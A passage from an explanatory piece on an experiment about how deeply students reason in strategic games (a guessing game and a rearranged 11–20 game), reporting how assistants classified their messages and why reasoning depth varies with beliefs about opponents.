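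The contrast with the choices may arise because that comparison treats 19 as the deepest choice in the rearranged game. If many people chose 19 after little or no reasoning, the choices would hide any stability in how deeply people reason. The messages avoid this problem, but a student who writes long explanations gives the assistants more evidence of reasoning in both games, which could by itself produce a small correlation. The correlation can't come from one assistant's impression of a student, because different assistants classified the two games.

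Even in the students' messages, depth of reasoning depended heavily on the game. Reading the messages cautiously, the assistants placed 22% of the students they could classify at level 0 in the guessing game, compared with 63% in the rearranged 11–20 game. They placed 27% at level 0 when the boxes were in the ordinary order, but by then the students had practised on two other arrangements.

People may reason to different depths from game to game partly because their beliefs about their opponents change. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen, Fong and Lin in which people's levels were more stable when they played against robots whose levels they knew. A player facing a person has to guess in each new game how far that person will think, and her best choice depends on that guess.
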